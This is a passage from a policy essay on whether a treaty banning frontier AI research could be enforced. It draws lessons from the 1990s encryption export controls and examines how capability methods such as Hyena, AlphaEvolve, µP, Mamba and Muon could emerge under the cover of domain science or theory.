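Foreign supply mattered mostly through this commercial pressure. Companies feared losing customers to European and Asian competitors, but the government had formally declined to consider whether similar products were available abroad. European governments had also become less cooperative after reports that Echelon, an American and British interception network, might be spying on their companies. In June 2000, they ended export controls on encryption within the European Union and to several other countries, and the United States made similar changes in July.

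Even so, circumvention probably had some influence. Diffie and Landau count open-source software among the main causes of the change, because the government couldn't control its spread and couldn't be confident that courts would let it try. The 2000 rule made an exception for open-source software. The government also avoided a possible Supreme Court loss in Bernstein's case by changing the rules.

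### How well the controls had worked

Diffie and Landau opposed the controls but think the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. It also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no licence was needed. Many companies sold the weaker, exportable version of a product everywhere, because two versions cost more than one and still had to work together, and foreign customers would have seen that Americans were getting a stronger product. A National Research Council panel also concluded in 1996 that export policy was holding back strong encryption in the United States.

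Ian Grigg, whom Muffett quotes, calls the liberalization "a tactical withdrawal" and believes the activists lost. That may be too pessimistic, but their success with PGP was limited. People who cared enough about privacy to install it could have strong encryption throughout the 1990s, while most people used whatever encryption their ordinary software included.

Nobody knows how much sooner that software would have had strong encryption without the controls. Diffie and Landau also attribute the delay to technical difficulty and high initial cost, and they concede that American demand was never strong enough to cover the cost of separate domestic versions. The controls probably caused some years of the delay, but not all of it.

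### From ciphers to training methods

A ban on AI research would attempt what the American government failed to achieve in the 1970s. Under the export rules, an American could invent a cipher, use it at home and publish a paper about it. The scanning project depended on that freedom, because its organisers started from a legal book and insisted that everything they did was lawful. MIRI's agreement would leave no legal route for prohibited research, since governments would have to stop people from doing the work at all. Some would carry on illegally, as the people who smuggled PGP did, but volunteers like the 80 proofreaders might be much harder to find.

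A leaked training method would also be less useful than a leaked cipher. Anyone with a personal computer could copy PGP and immediately get its full protection. If someone leaked an optimizer that halved the compute needed for training, a group with sixteen H100s could do two weeks' work in one, but a group without chips would gain almost nothing. A compute cap would therefore limit the damage from a leak, while encryption had no comparable limit.

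A training method can be much easier to smuggle than encryption software. PGP 5.0 filled 6,000 pages, whereas the formula for an optimizer may fit on one line, and a researcher who changes jobs can simply remember it. Richey could justify treating a book and a disk differently because typing or scanning the book took effort, but copying such a short formula would take almost none.

The effect of export controls on mass-market software is more encouraging for supporters of a ban. The controls most constrained large companies, which had too much to lose by breaking the law, and only large companies can afford to train frontier models. A research ban could therefore slow frontier AI for years even if enthusiasts kept exchanging prohibited methods.

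Frontier AI labs would also have a stronger motive to fight the rules than software companies had in the 1990s, because more capable models are their main product, while encryption was a supporting feature of the software companies' products. An international agreement would at least weaken the argument that worked well against the export controls, which was that foreign competitors would take the business.

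## Research presented as applied science

US export rules in the 1990s exempted printed books, and activists used that exemption to get PGP out of the country. The closest equivalent in MIRI's agreement is its permission for application-specific research. Scher and colleagues say governments should encourage work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks, provided it does not advance general cognitive capabilities.

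Scientists in these fields train neural networks with much the same methods as language-model laboratories. A ban on certain methods can therefore block biologists who don't work on language models, and an exemption for biology can allow research on a method that works just as well on text.

### Science that a list would stop

Building ESM3, a model that designs proteins, required several of the methods that topic lists tend to name. A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a three-dimensional shape. EvolutionaryScale, the company that built the model, reports in *ESM3* that researchers converted shape and function into tokens so that a transformer could process them alongside the chain. They hid some of the tokens and trained the model to fill them in. Because laboratories had measured too few real shapes, they added hundreds of millions of synthetic examples, and they later improved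 the model with feedback on its own designs. The preprint *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024) gives the training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about 7% above MIRI's cap.

Evo 2 is a model that analyzes and generates DNA sequences. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a version with 40 billion parameters trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual rule of thumb, training it took about 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12), or 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than twice the cap. The rule is approximate here because researchers derived it for transformers and Evo 2 has a different architecture. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* calls the model similar in scale to the most powerful language models. The comparison is generous, but inspectors couldn't tell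 from the model's size alone that it was a biology project.

Weather models can be much smaller. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, published in 2023, for about four weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips. That comes to 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP at the chips' full rated speed, or about 8.5 × 10^21 at a more realistic 40% of that speed. Both estimates are close to the 10^22 threshold for reporting a run and far below the cap.

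| | ESM3 (proteins) | Evo 2 (DNA) | GraphCast (weather) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer with tracks for chain, shape and function | StripedHyena 2, which uses little attention | Network that passes information over a mesh around the globe |
| Form of the data | Shapes converted into tokens | One token per DNA letter | Measurements on a grid |
| Training scheme | Filling in hidden tokens, then feedback on its own designs | Passages of 8,192 letters, then up to a million | Forecasts of six hours, then of up to three days |
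| Training compute | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP | About 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | About 10^22 FLOP |

A list that named new architectures and training methods without qualification would restrict all three projects. MIRI's agreement is more lenient, because its entry on training methods covers only general-purpose systems, and a model trained only on DNA isn't one. But the limits in Article IV apply to every training run, whatever the data, so ESM3 and the larger Evo 2 would need exemptions.

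The cap alone would set biology back fairly little. EvolutionaryScale could have complied by using about 7% less compute. Brixi and colleagues also trained a version of Evo 2 with 7 billion parameters on about 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the cap. The larger version was more sensitive to deletions in some RNA genes and tracked the decay of human messenger RNA more closely, but the smaller one is also useful. A ban on the new architecture would probably have set biology back more, because the architecture greatly reduced the compute needed to train on passages of a million letters.

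Under the allowlist for runs above 10^22 FLOP, the technical body would have had to approve StripedHyena 2 before anyone could train even the smaller Evo 2. The agreement doesn't provide for approving a technique in only one field. Once StripedHyena 2 was approved so that geneticists could use it, a language-model developer could use it too, unless inspectors found another reason to refuse the run. The technical body could fix this by attaching a field of use to each approval, but the list would become longer and more complicated.

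### The Hyena family, from text to DNA and back

Evo 2's architecture came out of research on language. In a transformer, attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a passage quadruples the computation. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli et al., 2023) replaced attention with two operations that need less computation. A long convolution gives each token a weighted sum of the tokens before it, with weights that depend on how far back they are. Gating then multiplies the result by numbers calculated from the text, so that content as well as distance affects the output. The computation for a passage of L tokens grows roughly as L × log L instead of L², so doubling the length slightly more than doubles the computation.

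A Hyena model with 335 million parameters matched a transformer at predicting text in passages of about 2,000 tokens, using 20% less training compute. At 64,000 tokens, the Hyena operation ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention.

Longer passages are useful in genetics because parts of a genome can affect one another across more than 100,000 letters, while earlier transformer models of DNA read at most about 4,000 tokens. Four months after the language paper, several of the same people published *HyenaDNA* (Nguyen, Poli and colleagues, 2023). They replaced a transformer's attention with Hyena and trained the model on the human genome, with up to a million letters at a time. They also developed a training schedule that starts with passages of 64 letters and doubles the length at each stage, which cut training time by 40% for passages of 450,000 letters. Earlier work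 on transformers had introduced the idea of starting with short passages.

This line of research then returned to text with StripedHyena, which mixes Hyena layers with attention. The references in *Pretrained Hybrids with MAD Skills* (2024) date it to December 2023. In 2024, the first Evo, a DNA model, used the same architecture. NVIDIA lists Evo with 7 billion parameters and 300 billion letters of training data, which imply about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, just above MIRI's reporting threshold.

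StripedHyena 2 followed in 2025. *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) has language models in its title, but its main measurements of quality come from DNA. At 40 billion parameters, the architecture trained 1.2 to 2.9 times as fast as an optimised transformer, with the largest speedup on long sequences. The speedup hardly depends on the subject, because a chip takes the same time to process a sequence whatever its tokens represent.

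The gain in quality does depend on the subject. In a comparison of models with 7 billion parameters, attention alone reached a perplexity of 3.09 on DNA, and the best mixture of convolutions reached 2.83. Perplexity is roughly the number of letters the model is still choosing between, so guessing at random among DNA's four letters would score 4. Ku and colleagues explain that convolutions suit data split into single letters, while attention is better at retrieving a particular item from much earlier in the sequence. Most language models read tokens of several letters, so part of the advantage on DNA may not carry over to them.

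A language-model laboratory could therefore have taken a large speed gain from a genetics project and only needed to check whether quality held up on text. The developers released their training code, so the laboratory wouldn't have had to reconstruct anything. In July 2025, Liquid AI, a company where two of the paper's authors worked, released a family of small language models called LFM2, which combine short gated convolutions with attention. The design resembles one of the three convolutions in StripedHyena 2. This resemblance doesn't prove that the DNA work improved LFM2, because the same people had worked on language first and the original Hyena already contained short convolutions.

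The Hyena researchers had no reason to relabel their work. But if a law had banned new architectures for language models in March 2023, just after the first paper, the group could have continued on DNA for two years, honestly and with good scientific results, and developed most of what a language-model laboratory would need. People would also have carried the knowledge to such laboratories. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, for example, co-authored the StripedHyena 2 paper as an independent researcher and was at OpenAI by the time it appeared.

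Checks at journals would have come too late, because the peer-reviewed version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), appeared in *Nature* about a year after the preprint.

### AlphaEvolve and the replaceable goal

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can switch fields with even less effort. It uses language models to search for better computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two main parts, a generator and an evaluator. The user supplies a starting program and the evaluator, a second program that scores each candidate. The generator, a language model, rewrites some of the better candidates. The evaluator scores the new versions, the best ones join the pool of candidates, and the cycle repeats.

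AlphaEvolve does mathematics when its evaluator checks a geometric construction, and it can make AI training cheaper when its evaluator times a piece of code on a chip. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for science, lists mathematical constructions among AlphaEvolve's uses, along with data-center scheduling, circuit design and chip code for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in training a model. Google said in its announcement that the system had sped up one such piece of code for its Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If both figures are right, that code had accounted for about a twentieth of the training time.

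These are the company's own figures, and outsiders can't check them without access to Gemini. Later work is better evidence that the approach is general than that the gain is as large as reported. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the system to code that computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same kind, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems. Laboratories without Google's resources can therefore run similar searches.

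AlphaEvolve would be hard to cover with a topic list. Its search doesn't change any model's parameters, so it falls outside MIRI's definition of training methods, and its mathematical results are plainly scientific discovery. A saving of 1% wouldn't count as dramatic either. Like FlashAttention, the faster code doesn't reduce the number of FLOP, but it would let a small, unmonitored cluster do more in a week.

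The greater concern is that a user could change the evaluator. If the new evaluator trained a small language model and scored the remaining error, the same system would be searching for better optimizers. A company that had bought the system for chemistry would need to replace only the evaluator and the starting program. The British bill's entry on automated AI research comes closer to covering this use, provided a court found the system autonomous enough.

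### How often methods transfer

Most methods invented for a scientific field probably never help language models, many because they are too closely tied to their subject. For example, GraphCast's mesh fits the surface of a globe, and ESM3's tokens for protein shapes have no counterpart in text.

Even methods meant for language usually disappoint. Ku and colleagues name about ten changes to the transformer that worked, and write that "remarkably few proposals" besides these have delivered consistent gains at scale. They add that mixtures of attention with its best-known substitutes, designed to use less compute, have struggled to replace the plain transformer. The substitutes save compute only on very long passages, where their quality also falls furthest behind, and they are generally slower under normal pre-training conditions. Ku and colleagues are promoting a rival architecture, but their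 view fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that two changes produced most of the measured progress up to 2023.

This evidence is indirect because it concerns methods originally proposed for language. It would be hard to count directly the methods that people took from biology or physics, tried on text and abandoned, because researchers rarely publish such failures.

Research in an exempted field can also be important to other kinds of AI. In 2015, researchers at Microsoft trained much deeper image-recognition networks than before by having layers add their results to their input instead of replacing it. Transformers have used these residual connections since 2017. MIRI's drafters want their definition of AI to exclude image recognition, which is mostly harmless as a finished product, but this method from image-recognition research proved useful for almost every large model that came later.

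A low rate of transfer is a good reason to allow most domain research, but it doesn't make allowing all of it safe. Suppose scientists invent 2,000 training methods a year for their own fields, 1% of these also work on text, and each of those saves 3% of the compute. If the savings multiplied fully, the 20 methods would cut compute to 0.97^20, or about 54%, of the original, close to a twofold gain every year. In practice, the savings would overlap and the gain would be smaller. But a single method as useful as residual connections could matter more than all 20, and it would look like the other 1,999 when its inventor applied for permission.

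### What an applicant can know

An applicant can truthfully describe her data, her purpose and her plan. Whether her work will advance general capabilities depends on experiments she may not want to run. Even a method's inventors can't reliably predict how it will behave elsewhere, and Ku and colleagues advise testing the arrangement of layers again for each new task or domain. A language-model laboratory could probably guess best, but it would have a stake in the answer.

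The permission is also unclear about whether the model or the method has to stay narrow. Evo 2 is a narrow model. As a safety measure, its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants) from its training data, and the finished model predicted those viruses' DNA badly. A model that struggles with unfamiliar DNA could not be expected to do unrelated tasks such as writing legal contracts. But anyone can train the same architecture on other kinds of data.

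Three invented proposals show how the permission might work:

- A cancer clinic wants to retrain Evo 2 on patients' genes, using standard methods, to judge which mutations are dangerous.
- A seismology institute wants to invent an architecture that can read a year of ground vibrations at once.
- A battery company wants to use a system like AlphaEvolve to find faster code for simulating new materials.

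The clinic clearly qualifies. It would only have to keep its run below 10^23 FLOP, the agreement's separate limit for retraining models from before it took effect, and a clinic is unlikely to approach that. The seismologists can't know whether they qualify, because an architecture that processes a year of vibrations with little compute might do the same with books, or it might work only on smooth signals. The battery company's results wouldn't advance anything general, but the company would be running a system that could also search for training methods.

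Officials could replace the permission's broad wording with a more specific test. The table shows how five possible tests would treat the proposals.

| Test for allowing the work | Cancer clinic | Seismology institute | Battery company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application is new | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The method is not new | Allowed | Restricted | Allowed if it uses an existing system |
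| The training data come only from the field | Allowed | Allowed | Doesn't apply, since it trains no model |
| The finished model does poorly on general benchmarks | Allowed | Allowed | Doesn't apply |
| The method doesn't help a small language model | Allowed, since there is nothing new to try | Depends on the trial | Depends on what the system finds |

Testing whether the application is new would not prevent relabelling, because a laboratory can always find an application that nobody has tried. Checking the training data is easy and would catch a language model disguised as a biology project, but Hyena's development on DNA would have passed. General benchmarks would also miss such work, because a DNA model would fail an exam in English even if its architecture were useful for language models. They also come too late, since someone has to train the model first.

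A test of whether the method is new would come closer to the drafters' concern, and officials could often apply it from the research plan. It would also preserve many of the benefits. EvolutionaryScale reports that BioNTech and InstaDeep retrained an existing protein model to detect variants of the COVID virus, and that it flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. Such projects mostly apply existing methods. But the test would have restricted ESM3, Evo 2 and GraphCast, each of which needed something new. Officials would also have to decide how large a change makes a method new.

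Trying the method on a small language model measures what drafters want to know and takes little compute. Training a model with 335 million parameters, the size used in the Hyena paper, on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or a little over nine hours on one H100.

The trial is itself the kind of research the ban is meant to prevent. A seismologist who runs it learns whether she has invented a better language model. Officials could run it for her in private, but they would then accumulate the most promising banned methods and have to keep them secure. A small trial can also mislead. Hyena passed one in 2023 with its 20% saving, but two years later Ku and colleagues still described the transformer as the standard architecture for language models.

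A sensible procedure would probably let new applications of known methods proceed without review and require the trial only for new methods. The clinic could then start at once, while the seismologists would wait for the trial's result. If their architecture did help with text, neither of the agreement's two tiers would suit it. If the work were classified as prohibited, they could not develop it even for earthquakes. If it were classified as controlled, they could continue under monitoring, but they could also publish a design that any language-model laboratory could copy, because Article VIII forbids publication only for prohibited research.

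## Research presented as theory

A laboratory that couldn't pass off a training method as research in another field, such as earthquake science, might publish the mathematics behind it instead. A proof about infinitely wide networks involves no training run and may never mention compute, but readers can sometimes use it to reduce the compute needed for training. They work out which choice the proof supports, implement it in a training program, and test whether the program now needs less compute. The mathematics contributes much more to the reduction in some cases than in others.

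### Settings that survive a change of size

Before a training run, developers choose a learning rate, the spread of the random starting values, and other settings. Bad choices can ruin a run, so developers like to try many combinations, but this is too expensive with the largest models. Settings that work on a small model often fail on a large one. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues measured this problem on a simple image network. When they widened its layers from 256 units to 8,192, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold.

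A toy network with n units shows why. Its output for an input x is (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ)x. Usually, each u starts at a random value of about 1 and each v at about 1/√n, with random signs. The products mostly cancel, so their sum is about 1 whatever n is. One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds θu to each v and θv to each u, where θ depends on the error. The new output then contains the term θ(u₁² + … + uₙ²). Squares can't cancel, so this term is about θn. The step therefore changes the output of a 256-unit network by about 256θ and that of an 8,192-unit network by about 8,192θ, which is enough to wreck the larger network.

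Yang and Hu's remedy, maximal update parametrization (µP), starts each v at about 1/n, divides its learning rate by n, and multiplies the learning rate of each u by n. The troublesome term shrinks from θn to θ. The matching term from the changes in u is θn(v₁² + … + vₙ²), which is also about θ because each v² is about 1/n². A step therefore changes the output by the same amount at any width, so a learning rate that works for the narrow network should also work for the wide one.

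For networks trained with Adam, the full rule is short. When the width grows by a factor of m, µP changes the settings as follows:

| Parameters | Variance of starting values | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden layers | Divided by m | Divided by m |
| Output layer | Divided by m² | Divided by m |

The usual practice is to divide the output layer's variance only by m and use one learning rate everywhere. Transformers also need a change to the scale of the attention scores.

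Yang and colleagues tested the rule on a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with 6.7 billion parameters. They searched for settings on a model 168 times smaller and copied them to the large one. The search used 7% of the compute needed to train the large model, whereas trying ten settings at full size would have used 1,000%. The tuned model performed about as well as the published GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, which took nearly twice the compute to train. But it also differed from the published models in how it handled word positions and in the precision of its arithmetic, so µP may not explain all of the improvement.

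Later work has supported the method more than the explanation. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) call the existing theory inadequate. They find that nearly all of µP's benefit with AdamW comes from a higher learning rate in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers. Under standard practice, that layer learns too slowly in wide models. A developer could have found this by trial and error, without any theory of infinite width.

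Developers still use µP but have to adapt it. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes extensive use in ordinary language models, but cites evidence that the settings transfer mainly early in training unless developers also adjust weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters. Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) had to extend the mathematics in *GQA-μP* to derive the rule for grouped-query attention, a memory-saving form of attention. Some developers instead find the best settings for several small models and extrapolate the trend, without using µP.

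### From polynomials to Mamba

The second example began with a question about memory. A recurrent network has to compress everything it has read so far into a fixed set of numbers. Gu, Dao and colleagues (2020), in *HiPPO*, treated the inputs as a curve and asked which polynomial with N coefficients comes closest to it at each moment. They proved that the best coefficients c follow a simple equation as new input f arrives:

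rate of change of c = A × c + B × f

Here A is a matrix and B a list of numbers, and both follow from how much weight the designer gives to each part of the past. If every past input counts equally, the rule for step k becomes

new c = (1 − A/k) × old c + (B/k) × new input

With a single coefficient, A and B both equal 1, and the rule computes a running average. Further coefficients describe the curve's slope, its bends and finer detail. Because A has a special structure, the number of operations per update is proportional to N, instead of the N² a general matrix would need.

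Gu and colleagues put this memory into a recurrent network and reached 98.3% accuracy on a test with scrambled images of handwritten digits, more than a percentage point above the previous best for such networks. The test was tiny by the standards of language modelling. In 2021, Gu and others built a network layer called S4 from equations of this kind, starting from HiPPO's matrix. They trained it as a long convolution, the operation that Hyena later adopted. In Mamba, which Gu and Tri Dao released in December 2023, the equations change with each token, so the layer can learn which tokens to remember, such as a name rather than a comma.

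These designs, called state-space models, save compute on long passages. Unlike attention, the layer does the same amount of work for each token however long the passage is. When the trained model generates text, it also uses a fixed-size set of numbers instead of attending to every earlier token.

In 2026, developers mostly use Mamba layers alongside attention. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) uses one such hybrid in its experiments, an Nvidia model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. Mamba's matrix is much simpler than HiPPO's, so it is hard to say how much of Mamba's success depends on the original theorem. But the theorem gave researchers a reason to try equations that few language-model developers were considering.

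### Muon and the choice of a norm

The optimizer Muon came from asking how to measure the size of a change to a matrix. Most of a transformer's parameters sit in matrices. Suppose G is the slope of the error for one matrix, and ΔW is the change that the optimizer is about to make. A cautious optimizer picks the ΔW that minimizes

(G · ΔW) + (λ/2) × (size of ΔW)²

The first part estimates how much the change will reduce the error. The second penalizes large changes because the estimate is accurate only for small ones, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A norm is a measure of size, and *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) shows that different norms produce different optimizers. Measuring the change by its ordinary length gives plain gradient descent. Measuring it by its largest entry gives a rule that uses only the sign of each slope, which is what Adam becomes if it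 stops averaging over past steps.

The spectral norm measures the most that a matrix can stretch any input. If G = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of each one, the best change under this norm is a multiple of −UVᵀ, which keeps the directions and makes all the strengths equal. If G has strengths of 10 and 0.1, plain gradient descent moves 100 times as far in the first direction as in the second, whereas this rule moves equally far in both.

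Calculating U and V exactly is slow. Bernstein and Newhouse suggest repeating a simple formula instead:

X → 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX

Each repetition pushes every strength towards 1. A strength of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Muon, which Keller Jordan published in a blog post later in 2024 with Bernstein, Newhouse and others, uses a faster version. At each step it does the following:

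- add the new slope to a running total of past slopes, M = μ × (old M) + G, where μ is slightly below 1
- apply the formula 3.4445X − 4.7750XXᵀX + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X five times to a rescaled copy of M
- subtract the result, times the learning rate, from the parameters

Five rounds of the faster formula multiply a very weak strength by almost 500, compared with about 8 for the simple one.

Muon needed further work before it suited large models. According to *MuonAll* (2025), a team led by J. Liu added weight decay and adjusted the size of the updates, then trained a model with 16 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens. Later in 2025, *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* reported that Muon reached any given error with 48–52% of the FLOP that AdamW needed.

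More careful comparisons found smaller gains. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) measured a speedup in training tokens of only about 10% for models with 1.2 billion parameters. A variant that holds the size of each matrix fixed gave 20–30%. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) trained pairs of small models from the same starting values, and Muon reached a lower error in all 20 pairs with the same data. On language, though, AdamW did better when both optimizers ran for the same amount of time, because extra calculations took up more than half of Muon's training time.

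That overhead is for basic code on one chip and would matter less in a large run. *Dion* (2025) puts the theoretical overhead at 0.5% for a model with 405 billion parameters, but existing programs can't get that low because they repeat some of the work on several chips.

The evidence on larger models is mixed. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Muon matched or beat AdamW in runs of up to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and unlike AdamW it kept improving when each step used more examples. But *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) found that Muon's lead in pre-training shrank as models grew. Models trained with Muon also forgot more of what they had learned when trained further on mathematics questions.

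Leading laboratories have adopted Muon anyway. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using it for most of the model because training was faster and more stable, with AdamW for the embeddings, the output layer and a few other parts. This fits Bernstein and Newhouse's argument that different layers need different norms. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) refines the method by treating each attention unit separately, and says that the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also found this helpful.

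Whether Muon's saving counted as dramatic under MIRI's agreement would probably depend on what it was compared with. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) found that about 90% of the benefit claimed for one addition to Muon disappeared in small models once the ordinary version was tuned equally carefully.

### Dividing compute between parameters and text

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's error from its size and training data. The formula behind the Chinchilla recipe is

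L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the error, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the error that no amount of either can remove. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments.

The 6 in the rule of thumb for training compute, 6ND, comes from counting operations. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and calculating the slopes takes about twice as many operations again. With the compute C fixed, a developer who chooses N has also chosen D, which is C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula and setting its slope to zero gives the best split:

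αA/N^α = βB/D^β

If α and β are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters, D/N, is (B/A)^(1/α) at any compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that values of about 0.35 for α and 2.85 for B/A produce the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. At MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, this rule gives about 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens.

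Getting the ratio wrong wastes compute. With the same constants, a developer who used 2 tokens per parameter would need about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same error, and one who used only 1 would need 2.1 times as much. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher in that range. When those models were developed, the best available guide was the Kaplan recipe, which, according to the same source, went wrong by relying on the early part of many unfinished training runs.

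The algebra takes a few lines, but finding the constants took many experiments. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and four times the text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tasks.

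Developers now treat 20 tokens per parameter as a reference point and often train on much more text. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) explains that many open models are smaller than the formula's optimum because smaller models are cheaper to run. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion tokens, about 39 per parameter, and the Nvidia hybrid had 100 per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024) also cites work in which the best ratio depended on the data and was lower for better text.

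### Where an entry would have applied

Suppose a law had restricted research on "architectures, optimizers and efficiency methods" throughout this period.

| | Mathematics already available | First paper the entry would cover | Would MIRI's allowlist stop its use in a large run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| µP | Papers on infinitely wide networks, up to 2021 | *Tensor Programs V* (2022) | Probably not |
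| State-space models | Theory of polynomials | *HiPPO* (2020), for its recurrent network | Yes |
| Muon | A matrix iteration from 1970 | *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) if the entry covers analysis, otherwise Muon itself | Yes |
| Compute-optimal split | Ordinary calculus | Kaplan's 2020 paper, arguably; Hoffmann and colleagues' (2022), clearly | No |

The entry would have covered the 2022 paper on µP but not the 2021 paper that introduced it. In the 2021 paper, Yang and Hu studied what networks learn as their width approaches infinity, and worked out the µP rule for plain gradient descent. The 2022 paper extended the rule to Adam and showed that it saved money. By then, a laboratory with a good mathematician could have made the extension in private.

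The entry would have covered HiPPO only because its inventors tested it in a network. Without the experiments, the paper would have been about approximating curves, which engineers have studied for decades in signal processing. A laboratory that wanted to avoid the entry could publish the equations without the network.

This kind of relabelling is easy because the description would be true. Microsoft's *µTransfer*, a company post about the 2022 paper, describes the method as a result of "fundamental research", and the method did grow out of years of theoretical work. A laboratory that wanted others to use a banned method could describe it the same way.

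MIRI's Article VIII neither lists theory nor exempts it. A theorem about infinitely wide neural networks doesn't itself improve a training method, so it would probably fall outside the entry on training methods. It also doesn't fit the permission for application-specific research, because it has no particular application. A theorist would have to rely on the general test of whether research materially advances toward ASI, and she may not know whether hers does.

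The allowlist for large runs would catch some of the four cases more reliably than others. Inspectors who read training code would notice an unapproved optimizer such as Muon or a new kind of layer such as Mamba. But if they allowed a range of learning rates and starting values for each layer, µP would pass as ordinary tuning, much as Chinchilla's ratio would. They would also miss the theory that produces no new code.

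### Whether theory leads

Sceptics have a good case that theory mostly explains what practitioners already do. Adam appeared in 2014, and researchers later worked out its connection to the signs of slopes and to norms. Bernstein and Newhouse acknowledge in their title that the three optimizers they reinterpret already existed. One of these, Shampoo, dates from around 2017. When it doesn't accumulate past slopes, it makes the same kind of update as Muon, so the theory behind Muon partly simplified an older invention. HiPPO likewise reproduced an existing memory design based on models of biological neurons.

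Explanations can come years after a method is in use. µP was in use by 2022, but according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof that settings transfer across widths came in 2026 and covered only a simplified network with linear layers. Several laboratories had built models with Muon before *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) offered a theory of why it learns faster than plain gradient descent.

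Even so, µP and state-space models are fairly strong counterexamples. In both cases, researchers worked out the mathematics before they had a useful method, and used it to decide what to try. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, calls µP a "foundational breakthrough" but notes that it proved sensitive to details of the architecture in later experiments. Most of µP's benefit came from one layer's learning rate, but researchers still found the rule through mathematics.

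How often theoretical work produces a practical payoff depends on what one counts. Yang and colleagues describe their paper as the first major practical payoff from a theory they had built over six earlier papers. That is one success in seven papers, from an unusually productive programme.

Another rough measure is the share of progress that theory could have produced. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, 72% of the progress up to 2023 came from the transformer, which was not derived from a theorem. Chinchilla scaling accounts for another 16%, but whether it counts as theory is debatable because its central formula is a curve fitted to data. Theory could have produced at most 28% of the progress, or 12% if Chinchilla is excluded. The true share is probably much lower, because many of the remaining gains also came from trial and error. If the older estimate is right and the transformer accounted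 for only 20%, this method rules out very little. It also doesn't cover Muon, which came later.

These figures suggest that banning theory would slow AI much less than banning experiments. But supporters of a ban could reply that the share may rise if the ban works, because researchers who can't run large experiments would have more reason to look for results on paper. Some of those results would need only small tests. The search for GPT-3's settings took roughly 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the amount at which MIRI's agreement requires a report.

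### Reaching into mathematics

A ban on theory would be very hard to confine to AI. µP grew out of the central limit theorem, a basic result about sums of random numbers. HiPPO uses polynomials that appear throughout physics and engineering. Bernstein and Newhouse developed their matrix iteration for deep learning, then found that mathematicians had already published it in 1970 and 1971. An official who wanted to restrict "the mathematics of efficient training" would have to either restrict work by people who had never heard of a language model or judge theorems by what someone might later do with them.

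The theory also helps scientists who have little compute. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) uses µP to train networks that stand in for slow calculations in particle physics, because its team lacked the compute to tune every network separately. *Maximal Update Parametrization and Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer for Fourier Neural Operators* (2025) extends µP to networks that solve the equations of physical systems such as flowing air. The first project applied existing mathematics and the second needed new mathematics, but neither group was building a general model.

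The free-speech objection is also strongest here. A drafter could leave theorems alone and restrict the next step, turning a result into a training method and trying it on a language model. That rule would have covered Muon, Mamba and the 2022 paper on µP when each became useful. It would not have covered the 2021 paper, and a laboratory could still read such papers and test the ideas out of inspectors' view.

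## Research presented as safety work

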